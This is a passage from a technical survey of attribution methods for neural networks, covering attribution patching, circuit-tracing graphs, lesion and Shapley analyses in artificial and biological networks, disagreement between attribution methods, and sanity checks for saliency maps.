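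Kramár and colleagues found that gradients often miss the effect of swapping in a different query or key (the vectors that determine the attention weights). When one token already gets nearly all the weight, the softmax is almost flat, so the gradient is close to zero even if the swap would change the output. They therefore recompute the attention weights exactly after each swap and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

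Kramár and colleagues also found units with large effects that attribution patching missed because the estimates of their direct and indirect effects nearly cancelled. Suppose a unit raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, so the true effect is 0.10. If the linear approximation overstates the reduction by only 10%, the estimated effect is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. To prevent this, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This takes one backward pass per layer and loses the sign of the effect.

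In tests by Kramár and colleagues, plain attribution patching found the important units with less computation than the other fast methods they tried, and the corrections improved it further. They still recommend using it as a filter, ranking units by their estimated effects and then actually patching the highest-ranked ones. This second step catches inflated estimates but misses units whose estimates are wrongly near zero, so they also patch random groups of the remaining units to bound how large a missed effect could be.

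Researchers have since proposed several other corrections. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) lists methods that replace the gradient with the coefficients of relevance propagation, repair the gradient through softmax and normalisation, add a second-order term, or integrate the gradient along the change. Integrating along a single unit's path would be exact but would take more computation than making the swap. Integration saves time only if many units share a path.

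Their own method uses the fact that, on a single prompt, the errors of many units have the same sign. It measures the exact effects of a small sample of units, takes the median error, and adds it to every unchecked estimate. It uses the remaining time to check the largest estimates. On the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time only to check large estimates.

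Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. In an example with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Zhang and colleagues learned each attention head's typical error from some prompts, then used it to correct the head's estimated average effect over other prompts of the same task. On factual completion, this reduced the error in the averages by 75% to 79%. The correction gives a much better estimate of what a head usually does, but it takes a few thousand prompts to justify the extra computation. Even a perfect estimate would describe only the effect of swapping one unit while leaving the others alone. Zhang and colleagues warn that accurate individual effects don't show that a group of units will behave as expected when a researcher changes them all together.

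### Attribution graphs

Neurons and attention heads are awkward units for an explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, replaces the neurons with learned features that are easier to interpret. It then computes credits between these features and from the features to the output, producing a graph.

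The features come from a second network called a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to imitate the model's feed-forward layers. At layer ℓ, it takes the model's running state xˡ and computes a list of feature activations,

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_enc xˡ),

where JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Each feature can contribute to the output of its own feed-forward layer and all later ones:

ŷˡ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} aᵏ.

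Training minimises the difference between ŷˡ and the true output yˡ, plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token.

Substituting the transcoder for the feed-forward layers gives a replacement model. The replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

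A model that agrees with the original half the time isn't good enough to explain a particular prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local version for each prompt. They fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the true one. This guarantees that the local version reproduces the original output exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right.

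With these values fixed, the input to each feature is a weighted sum of the activations of earlier features, tokens and error terms. The edge from a source s to a target t is

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t},

where a_s is the activation of the source and w_{s→t} is the derivative of the target's input with respect to it, counting only routes that don't pass through another feature. This is gradient × activation, which is exact here because the system is linear up to the target's threshold. The edges into a feature add up to its input:

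h_t = Σ_s A_{s→t}.

The full graph can have millions of edges. Removing the weak ones typically leaves a graph with a tenth as many nodes that explains 20% less of the behaviour.

Ameisen and colleagues used such a graph to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. One path works out the last digit from features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9", while other paths estimate the size of the sum. The researchers then reversed the activation of the "ends in 6" features in the original model. It answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, however, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would predict.

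### What the graphs leave unexplained

The error terms are the most visible gap. They have edges to later features but none coming in, so tracing back from the output stops there. The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. The effect on a graph can be larger, because a path from the prompt to the output may pass through several layers. Ameisen and colleagues report two scores for graphs from the 18-layer model:

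| Score | Cross-layer transcoder | Separate transcoder per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness: share of the important nodes' inputs that don't come from error terms | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement: share of the influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The completeness score is different from the completeness axiom, which error terms satisfy as well as features do. About two fifths of the influence starts in error terms, even before any pruning. On an obfuscated request for malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, and the graph could not show why the model refused.

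Fixing the attention weights leaves another part of the computation out of the graphs. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. The graphs also omit inactive features, even when the model gave an answer because one feature suppressed another.

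Finally, the replacement may compute the same outputs in a different way. To check, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features in the original model and compared the effects on later features with the influence in the graph. The rank correlation between the two was 0.72, which is good enough for generating hypotheses. But when they perturbed both the original and the local replacement, the effects were similar one layer later and diverged over further layers, especially in size, which makes long chains of edges less trustworthy than short ones.

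Later work has concentrated on attention. An attention score depends on two positions, so Ameisen and colleagues suggested giving credit to pairs of features, one from each position. A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explained attention patterns by interactions between features and added them to the graphs. The OpenMOSS group instead learns sparse components for attention as well as for the feed-forward layers. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs, offers graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) provides code that outside researchers can use to build the original kind of graph for open models.

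### Lesions and what single lesions miss

The traditional method in neuroscience resembles occlusion. If damage to a region impairs a behaviour, researchers infer that the region contributes to it. As with occlusion, two regions that can replace each other both seem unimportant when damaged one at a time.

Sometimes a second lesion reverses the deficit caused by the first. *Causal functional contributions and interactions in the attention network of the brain* analyses experiments on cats in which deactivating the posterior parietal cortex or the superior colliculus on one side made the animal neglect the opposite half of its visual field. Deactivating further structures in the other hemisphere reversed the neglect. A single lesion would make the first region look indispensable, although the animal can attend to that half of its visual field without it.

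Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues proposed multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis for both kinds of network in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (2004). The players are neurons or regions instead of input features, and v(S) is performance when the elements in S are intact and all others are lesioned. Each element's credit is its Shapley value.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared this method with single lesions in a network of 19 neurons that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. The network scored 337 on average, against 148 for random play. Single lesions suggested that two input neurons mattered most and that output neuron 0 hardly mattered. Removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections was harmless, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than cutting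 any other connection.

Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". One input neuron excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Without the inhibition, it wins too often and the player freezes. If the exciting input is gone as well, there is nothing to inhibit. A simplified version of the two connections, with 1 for normal play and 0 for freezing, looks like this:

| Intact connections | Performance |
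|---|---|
| neither | 1 |
| exciting input only | 0 |
| self-inhibition only | 1 |
| both | 1 |

In the intact network, cutting only the self-inhibition lowers performance by 1, and cutting only the input doesn't change it. The Shapley values are ½ for the self-inhibition and −½ for the input. They add up to zero because the network plays as well with both connections as with neither. Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000 random orders on the real network and also found a large positive value for the self-inhibition and a large negative one for the input. Neuron 0 itself ranked first among the neurons.

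Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions gave biased results. That is fair if the aim is to find the parts that interact, but lesioning neuron 0 alone correctly showed that the trained network can play without it. The neuron's high credit must come from networks that have also lost other neurons, a state in which the trained network never operates. Shapley values for inputs raised a similar problem with unrealistic inputs. A Shapley value also doesn't explain what a neuron computes, as Fakhar and Hilgetag acknowledge. They understood the freezing only after examining the activity of the neurons involved.

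### Ablations in a worm

In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) applied the method to the roundworm *C. elegans*. They reanalysed experiments by Bargmann and Horvitz, who had destroyed sensory neurons with a laser and tested whether the worms could still find an attractive chemical. The score was the number of arrivals at the chemical minus the number at a control spot on the opposite side of the plate.

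The analysis covered eight pairs of neurons, so a full calculation needs results for 2⁸ = 256 combinations, but the data included only 31. Kaufman and colleagues fitted a regression to those 31 and used it to predict the other 225. When they left out one measured combination at a time, the regression explained 65% to 80% of the variance, depending on the chemical.

The neuron pair ASE had the highest credit for all four chemicals shown, which agrees with the original experiments. The pair ASH had negative credit, meaning that on average the worms did better without it. This fits other experiments, which show that ASH helps worms avoid toxic chemicals. For three of the four chemicals, ASE contributed less when ASH was intact.

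These credits depend heavily on the fitted regression, which supplied seven eighths of the values of v. Kaufman and colleagues argue that its errors tend to cancel in the average if the regression is unbiased. But 31 combinations are too few to show that it is unbiased, especially for worms that have lost many neurons at once. Direct evidence supports the finding about ASE well, but the exact division of credit among the minor neurons is less certain.

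Larger systems make the shortage of data much worse. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* treats 150 brain areas, plus the rest of the brain, as the players. Strokes also tend to damage neighbouring areas together, so many combinations never occur in any patient. In artificial networks, researchers can keep sampling combinations. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value (2006)* analysed networks of up to 100 elements, and Dixit (2025), in *Multidimensional Game-Theoretic Attribution of Function of Neural Units*, applied the method to the language model Mixtral-8x7B. Dixit's paper also gives each unit a separate credit for every output, such as every pixel of a generated image, and the same lesioned runs can be used for all the outputs.

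### What an experimenter can change

| | Artificial network | Nervous system |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a unit | any unit or connection, with an exact undo | laser ablation is permanent; cooling and magnetic stimulation wear off |
| Insert an activation from another input | exact | at best approximate, by stimulating cells |
| Hold everything else fixed | possible | other regions react and may adapt |
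| Test many combinations | limited by computing time | limited by animals, patients and time |
| Compute a gradient | one backward pass | impossible |

Brain lesions are harder to interpret for the reason given in the third row. Damage in one place can change activity in distant regions, even ones with no direct connection to it, and the brain can reorganise afterwards. The Space Invaders network couldn't reorganise because its weights stayed fixed. The graphs from Ameisen and colleagues hold even the attention weights fixed, which makes the credits exact but removes some of the ways the real model would respond.

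Conductance, attribution patching and attribution graphs need gradients, so a neuroscientist can apply them only to a model of the tissue, for example to the subunits of a model retina. To find out whether cells in the real retina play the same roles, she would still have to silence or stimulate them.

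## Why the methods disagree

The table lists the credits for the two-input example, f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + 2x₂, 2), at the input (1, 1). The baseline is (0, 0) unless the table gives another.

| Method | Credits (x₁, x₂) | What the credits measure |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | slope at the input |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | (0.19, 0.37) | average slope near the input |
| Occlusion | (0, 1) | fall in output when one feature is missing |
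| Gradient × input, LRP epsilon rule | (0, 0) | contribution, estimated from the slope at the input |
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | (2/3, 4/3) | share of the difference from the baseline |
| Shapley values | (1/2, 3/2) | share of the difference from the baseline |
| Expected gradients, baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) | (1/3, 7/6) | share of the difference from the average baseline output |
| LIME, equal weights | (1/2, 3/2) | coefficients of a linear fit to masked inputs |
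| LIME, more weight near the input | (1/3, 4/3) | coefficients of a linear fit to masked inputs |
| RISE | (1.5, 2) | average output while the feature is visible |
| Deconvolution, guided backpropagation | (0, 0) or (1, 2) | depends on how the network is wired |

Some of these numbers differ because they measure different things. All three values for x₂ are correct. The gradient is 0 because a small change in x₂ has no effect, occlusion gives 1 because removing x₂ would lower the output by 1, and Integrated Gradients gives 4/3 because x₂ accounts for two thirds of the increase over the baseline.

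Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, however, divide the same 2 units of output among the features, using the same baseline. They differ only in whether they assume that the features change from their baseline values together or one at a time, and no property of the function makes either assumption better. The two versions of LIME also make different assumptions about how to weight the masked inputs.

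When the baseline is moved to (1, 0), where the output is 1, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values, DeepLIFT and occlusion all give (0, 1). Only x₂ differs from this baseline, so it gets all the credit. Moving the baseline lowers the Integrated Gradients credit for x₁ from 2/3 to 0, four times as large a change as switching to Shapley values at the old baseline.

### Disagreement in practice

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. All but one thought the sizes of the credits could not be compared between methods. They instead checked whether the methods gave the same top five to ten features, in the same order and with the same signs.

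Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. For two methods a and b, with topₖ the k features that have the largest absolute credits,

feature agreement = |topₖ(a) ∩ topₖ(b)| / k.

Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same position in both lists. Sign agreement counts only the shared features that have the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. Rank correlation and the share of feature pairs in the same order apply to any set of features the user chooses.

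These measures can be misleading. If one method ranks five features A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, C, D, E, A, feature agreement is 1 but rank agreement is 0. Feature agreement can also be high by chance. COMPAS, one of the datasets, has seven features, so two random lists of five would share 71% of their entries on average.

The study compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on four datasets and, by its own count, eight models. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several defendants. The gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other.

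Some methods measure slopes and others measure contributions, and this division appeared even with logistic regression. For a linear model with weights (3, 1) and input (1, 10), the gradient measures slope and ranks x₁ first, by 3 to 1, while gradient × input measures contribution and ranks x₂ first, by 10 to 3. Both describe the model correctly, so a good part of the measured disagreement is harmless to anyone who knows which quantity they want.

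Agreement was lower for text. The model, which sorted news sentences by topic, was an LSTM, a type of language network older than the transformer. For the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, compared with about 0.02 for random rankings. Feature agreement between the gradient and gradient × input was 0.61. KernelSHAP had rank correlations of only 0.2 to 0.4 with the other methods, and LIME 0.4 to 0.6. Agreement doesn't seem to be any higher for transformers, since most methods correlated only weakly with occlusion in the tests on BERT by You and colleagues.

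For photographs, the results depended on the features. LIME and KernelSHAP divided credit among segmented regions, and their rank correlation was 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad divided it among pixels, and theirs was 0.001. But the two comparisons involve different methods as well as different features, so they can't show that larger features solve the problem. (A later section covers the variance between methods in vision models.)

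Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, against 7% for gradient × input. Common reasons were that a method had better theory or a more recent paper, or that its explanation matched their intuition. Matching intuition is a poor reason, because an explanation that confirms what the user expected can't reveal that the model works in an unexpected way. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, seven had personal rules of thumb for resolving them, five had no way to do so, and two would use some measure of faithfulness.

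### How much is due to the baseline?

Koenen and Wright argue that baselines cause most of the disagreement. They trained networks on simulated data in which every feature adds its own known effect:

Y = β₀ + Σⱼ g(Xⱼ)βⱼ + noise.

For each feature, they then correlated the credits with the true effects over 1,000 test cases, and repeated this with 200 networks. The credits from Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with the average input as baseline, and from methods that approximate Shapley values, followed the true effects closely. Those from gradient × input did so for linear effects but were unreliable for nonlinear ones. The credits from the gradient and SmoothGrad were close to guesses.

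This need not contradict Krishna and colleagues, because the two studies compare different things. In an additive model, changing the baseline shifts a feature's credit by the same constant in every case. That shift doesn't affect a correlation across cases, but it can change the ranking of features within one case. Suppose the model is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ averages 0 and x₂ averages 2, and the input is (1, 2.5). The credits are (1, 2.5) with a baseline of zero and (1, 0.5) with the average input as baseline. The top feature changes from x₂ to x₁, although the correlations would be perfect for both baselines.

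The simulations are good evidence that baselines matter, but they can't show that baselines are the main cause of disagreement in real models. In an additive model, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are identical, because each gives feature i exactly fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ), the change in its own term. They can differ only when features interact, as they do at the ceiling in the two-input example. Koenen and Wright acknowledge that their data had no interactions or correlated features.

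They also found that the methods that did worst could still be useful for identifying which features matter. In a simulation with 20 features, ten of which mattered, the gradient separated relevant from irrelevant features almost perfectly when the effects were linear. It did this better than Integrated Gradients with a single baseline, even though the gradient's credits had not tracked the size of the effects.

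### Linear fits to different neighbourhoods

A more general account comes from Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*. They show that eight common methods all fit a linear model g to the network f around the input x. A random variable ξ generates the surrounding inputs, and each method finds

g* = argmin over g of E_ξ[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)],

where the loss ℓ compares either the outputs of f and g or their slopes. The coefficients of g* are the credits.

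SmoothGrad matches the network's slopes at noisy copies of the input x, and the plain gradient is its limit as the noise shrinks. Integrated Gradients matches slopes along the line from zero to x, while gradient × input matches them only at the end of that line next to x. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion match the network's outputs at masked copies of x, but each weights the copies differently. Guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT don't fit this scheme.

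If f isn't linear, a linear g that fits it well in one neighbourhood will fit it badly in another. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all inputs. Every linear explanation is then wrong by at least d in some neighbourhood. Han and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem. The argument is simple, but it rules out a method that is best for every purpose.

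The way researchers alter the input also affects which methods do best in tests. Han and colleagues trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 national statistics, then altered the features that each method ranked lowest. If a ranking is good, this should barely change the prediction. When they set these features to zero, Integrated Gradients, gradient × input, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion did best. When they added noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

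Han and colleagues recommend choosing a method that recovers the model f when f is linear. For f(x) = w·x, the gradient and SmoothGrad return the weights w, while Integrated Gradients and the masking methods return wᵢxᵢ. For continuous data they therefore favour the gradient, SmoothGrad, or Integrated Gradients without the final multiplication by the input. Koenen and Wright use the same test case but reach the opposite conclusion, because they require attributions proportional to wᵢxᵢ. Experiments can't settle this disagreement, because it is about whether an attribution should measure sensitivity or contribution, not about how a linear model works.

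### When credits are no better than guessing

People can mistake a feature's contribution for the model's sensitivity to it. For example, a rejected loan applicant who sees a positive attribution for income may conclude that a slightly higher income would raise her score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such conclusions can be no better than guesses for a large class of methods, including Integrated Gradients and the marginal version of SHAP.

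In their set-up, a user wants to distinguish two ways in which the output might depend on feature j within a distance δ of its present value, such as rising and falling. She sees only the credits and may apply any decision rule to them. Sensitivity is her probability of being right about the least favourable model of one kind, and specificity is the same for the other kind. (This is the statistical meaning of sensitivity, unrelated to slopes.) The theorem states that

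specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is no better than tossing a coin. It requires the following conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means only that, if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the credit for its own function.
- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline, or at least some of the baseline distribution, lies more than δ away.
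- The possible models include every function that behaves in one of the two ways near the input and consists of linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this, but linear models do not.

The proof constructs two models with the same credits and different behaviour. With one feature, an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, consider

f_A(z) = z and f_B(z) = min(3z, 2 − z).

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness forces a credit of 1 for each. But at z = 1, f_A is rising and f_B is falling. Any rule that uses only the credit to decide whether a function is rising or falling will give the same answer for both, and so be wrong about one. For models with several features, linearity reduces the problem to functions like these. Bending the function outside a neighbourhood of the input can produce any credit without changing the function's behaviour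 inside that neighbourhood.

A worst case might never occur in a trained network, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used the credits to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. The changes covered 10% of the feature's range in each direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were near chance in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image tests used single pixels, which is a harsh standard, but the tabular results show that the problem isn't confined to contrived functions.

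The theorem shows that we can't infer the effect of a small change to a feature from that feature's share of the difference in output between the input and a distant baseline. It doesn't show that attribution is impossible. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but this is too strong, because Integrated Gradients satisfies both properties that the theorem assumes.

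A precise question about small changes can still have a reliable answer. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always distinguishes sensitive from insensitive models if the neighbourhood is small enough. For larger changes, they suggest running the model directly. To find out whether it responds to a feature at all, choose n random values of that feature within a range δ and check whether the output ever changes. If the output can't change by more than L times the change in the input, this never gives a false alarm, and it detects a response of size ε with probability

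1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs detect the response 92% of the time. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and ten pixels require roughly 20,000 runs.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about explanations of single predictions. These explanations provide information about the model's decision function only if the user can assume that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs. Someone auditing an unfamiliar network usually can't assume either.

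### Averaging, retraining and reporting

Averaging several methods doesn't solve the problem. In the two-input example, the average of the gradient, occlusion and Integrated Gradients is about (0.22, 0.78). These numbers are neither slopes nor the effects of removing a feature, and they add up to 1 instead of 2. Averaging Integrated Gradients and Shapley values is more sensible, because both divide the same difference, and their average, (7/12, 17/12), is still complete. But an average of complete and linear methods is also complete and linear, so the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues still applies.

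Agreement between methods is not strong evidence that they are right, because methods with a common flaw can agree on the wrong feature. LIME and SHAP, for example, both query the model on unrealistic inputs, and Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness to hide biased classifiers.

When two features are strongly correlated, equally accurate networks may rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete at once, and studies an ensemble method for trading off these properties. Averaging attributions over retrained models helps find features that predict an outcome in general, but it is less useful for explaining how one particular network handled someone's loan application.

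A developer could also train a network so that the methods agree, by penalising differences between the credits they assign. The simplest way for the network to reduce this penalty is to become more nearly linear around its inputs. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values, occlusion and gradient × input would then converge, although the plain gradient would still differ from them. If accuracy doesn't suffer, a simpler network may be worth having. But, like retraining for cleaner maps, this doesn't help explain a network already in use.

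Sarpong and Commey propose that studies report the assumptions behind their attributions, and offer a ten-item checklist for doing so. Their survey identifies five choices that define an attribution. Each of them changed the credits in an example from the earlier sections:

| Choice | Example | Credits |
|---|---|---|
| Value function: what a missing feature means | Shapley values for f = x₁ when x₂ always equals x₁, marginal or conditional | (1/2, 0) or (1/4, 1/4) |
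| Reference (baseline) | Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) or (1, 0) | (2/3, 4/3) or (0, 1) |
| Path | x₁ rises first or x₂ rises first | (1, 1) or (0, 2) |
| Perturbation distribution | LIME with equal weights or more weight near the input | (1/2, 3/2) or (1/3, 4/3) |
| Conservation rule | LRP on s − ReLU(s − 2), with or without constants in the denominator | (0, 0) or (2/3, 4/3) |

Reporting these choices won't make the methods agree, but it lets a reader tell whether results differ because of the assumptions or because of what the researchers measured. It also takes little effort, so there is little excuse for leaving it out. For an encoding model, researchers should also state whether the credits divide the predicted response or the prediction error. They could still try several baselines and publish only the most appealing map. To guard against that, they would have to choose the baseline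 before computing the attributions, or publish the results for every baseline they tried.

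## Testing whether an attribution reflects the model

Reporting the assumptions behind an attribution shows what it is meant to measure, but not whether it depends on what the network has learned. Researchers have no known correct attributions to compare it with, so they test it indirectly. For example, an attribution map that describes a trained network should change when the training is undone.

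### Random weights and shuffled labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two randomization tests. One replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers and compares the maps for the same image before and after. The researcher can randomize all the layers at once, in a cascade from the output layer down, or only one layer.

The other test trains a new network on images with shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained until the network got more than 95% of its training images right, which it can only do by memorising them, and its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses produces the same map for a CT scan as one trained on the real diagnoses, the map cannot be explaining how scans relate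 to diagnoses.

They randomized the weights of Inception v3, a classifier of ImageNet photographs, in 17 stages. They also used small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) for both tests. To compare two maps, they used four measures:

- the rank correlation of the absolute credits,
- the rank correlation of the signed credits,
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows,
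- the correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of the edges in each part of a map.

Unrelated random maps scored close to zero on all four. The main results were as follows.

| Method | Map after randomizing the weights | Map after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | changes | changes |
| Grad-CAM | changes | changes and becomes more fragmented |
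| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | signs change, outline of the object remains | signs change, outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | hardly changes | changes, but still highlights the digit |

The maps from Guided Grad-CAM also hardly changed when the weights were random. In a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, the guided backpropagation maps for trained and random weights were practically indistinguishable.

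Whether Integrated Gradients and gradient × input pass the test depends on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The other three measures stayed well above zero, and a person could still make out the photographed bird in the maps after several stages of randomization. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing, but its SSIM scores were about as high as those of guided backpropagation, possibly because its maps are coarse and smooth.

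### Why an untrained network can produce a convincing map

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no network or training, yet its output closely resembled some of the attribution maps. The closest matches came from guided backpropagation and its variants, the methods whose maps changed least in the tests. Someone who knows the answer is "bird" and sees the outline of a bird can easily mistake the outline for an explanation.

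A very small network shows how edges get into a map without any training. It applies one 3 × 3 filter w at every position of a grey-scale image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

∂f/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ · wₖₗ,

where k and l run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 where it is not. In a patch of clear sky, all nine values of a are the same, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, some of the ReLUs switch on or off and the gradient changes. The edges therefore appear in the map for almost any filter, including a random one.

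Multiplying by the input adds the outline of the object more directly. Suppose that 80% of the pixels in a picture of a digit are black, with a value of 0, and that two networks have completely unrelated gradients. With gradient × input, both maps are zero at the same 80% of pixels. If q is the share of black pixels and p = 1 − q, these ties alone produce a rank correlation between the absolute credits of

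3q / (3q + p²) ≈ 0.98.

The signed credits have an expected correlation of 0 if positive and negative gradients are equally likely at each remaining pixel. Two maps can thus look almost identical because they show the same digit, even though the networks have nothing in common. Sundararajan and Taly replied to the original results in 2018 that Integrated Gradients passes if the comparison keeps the signs. The signs are also worth keeping for an encoding model because they separate the parts of a stimulus that raise the predicted response from those that lower it.

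In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ by computing Integrated Gradients with and without it. On Inception, omitting the factor roughly halved the SSIM between the original and randomized maps. On BERT, fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the median similarity was close to zero with or without the factor. A word's credit is a sum over the dimensions of its embedding, and positive and negative terms in that sum can cancel. An embedding also has no outline, as an image does, that could appear in the map.

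The averages cover only about ten examples for each model, but the explanation is convincing. It implies that a method's failure on photographs is weak evidence of how it will do on text. The advice to compare maps with and without the factor is easy to follow.

### Does the result depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can make a good method fail a sanity check. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a trained network has to use the digit and a random network has nothing else to respond to. The correct map could therefore be similar for both networks. Many ImageNet photographs also contain a single centred object.

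They describe this as confounding, because the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher uses for the test. Their remedy is to average over several tasks t:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(t | x),

where S(x; M) is the map for image x and network M, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. The test of Adebayo and colleagues is the special case that includes only natural tasks.

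Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which they knew what the map should show. In one, each image combined two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. They trained a ResNet-18 classifier on these pairs to an accuracy of about 77%. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso, whereas the maps for a random network covered both pictures. In another experiment, each image contained a digit and either a rectangle or a circle. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape, and both methods highlighted the right object for each network.

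The evidence consists of example maps without similarity scores, which is a weakness because visual inspection proved so misleading. Still, a shift in highlighting from one object to another is hard to misread, and it shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights.

Yona and Greenfeld's result is compatible with the finding by Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation mostly reconstructs the image and hardly depends on the class. The map depends on which filters respond, and training can produce filters that don't respond to baboons. But because Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks, their result doesn't show that the method can distinguish two class scores of the same network, and the experiments by Nie and colleagues suggest that it can't.

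### Noise and features that survive

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that randomization and occlusion tests rank methods differently. They blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse than those three in the randomization test.

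Part of their explanation is that the similarity measures reward noise. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps in a small window, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is about zero, and so is the score. A program that ignored the network and drew a new random map each time would therefore get a nearly perfect result.

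Adding noise also improves the result of a method that isn't pure noise, even though it makes the method less informative. Suppose randomizing the weights leaves a method's map unchanged, so that the correlation is 1. Adding independent noise with the same variance as the map, both before and after randomization, lowers the correlation to 0.5. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps explain why the plain gradient does so well.

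The cascade also leaves much of the network intact. When only the upper layers are random, the network computes

f(x) = g(φ(x)),

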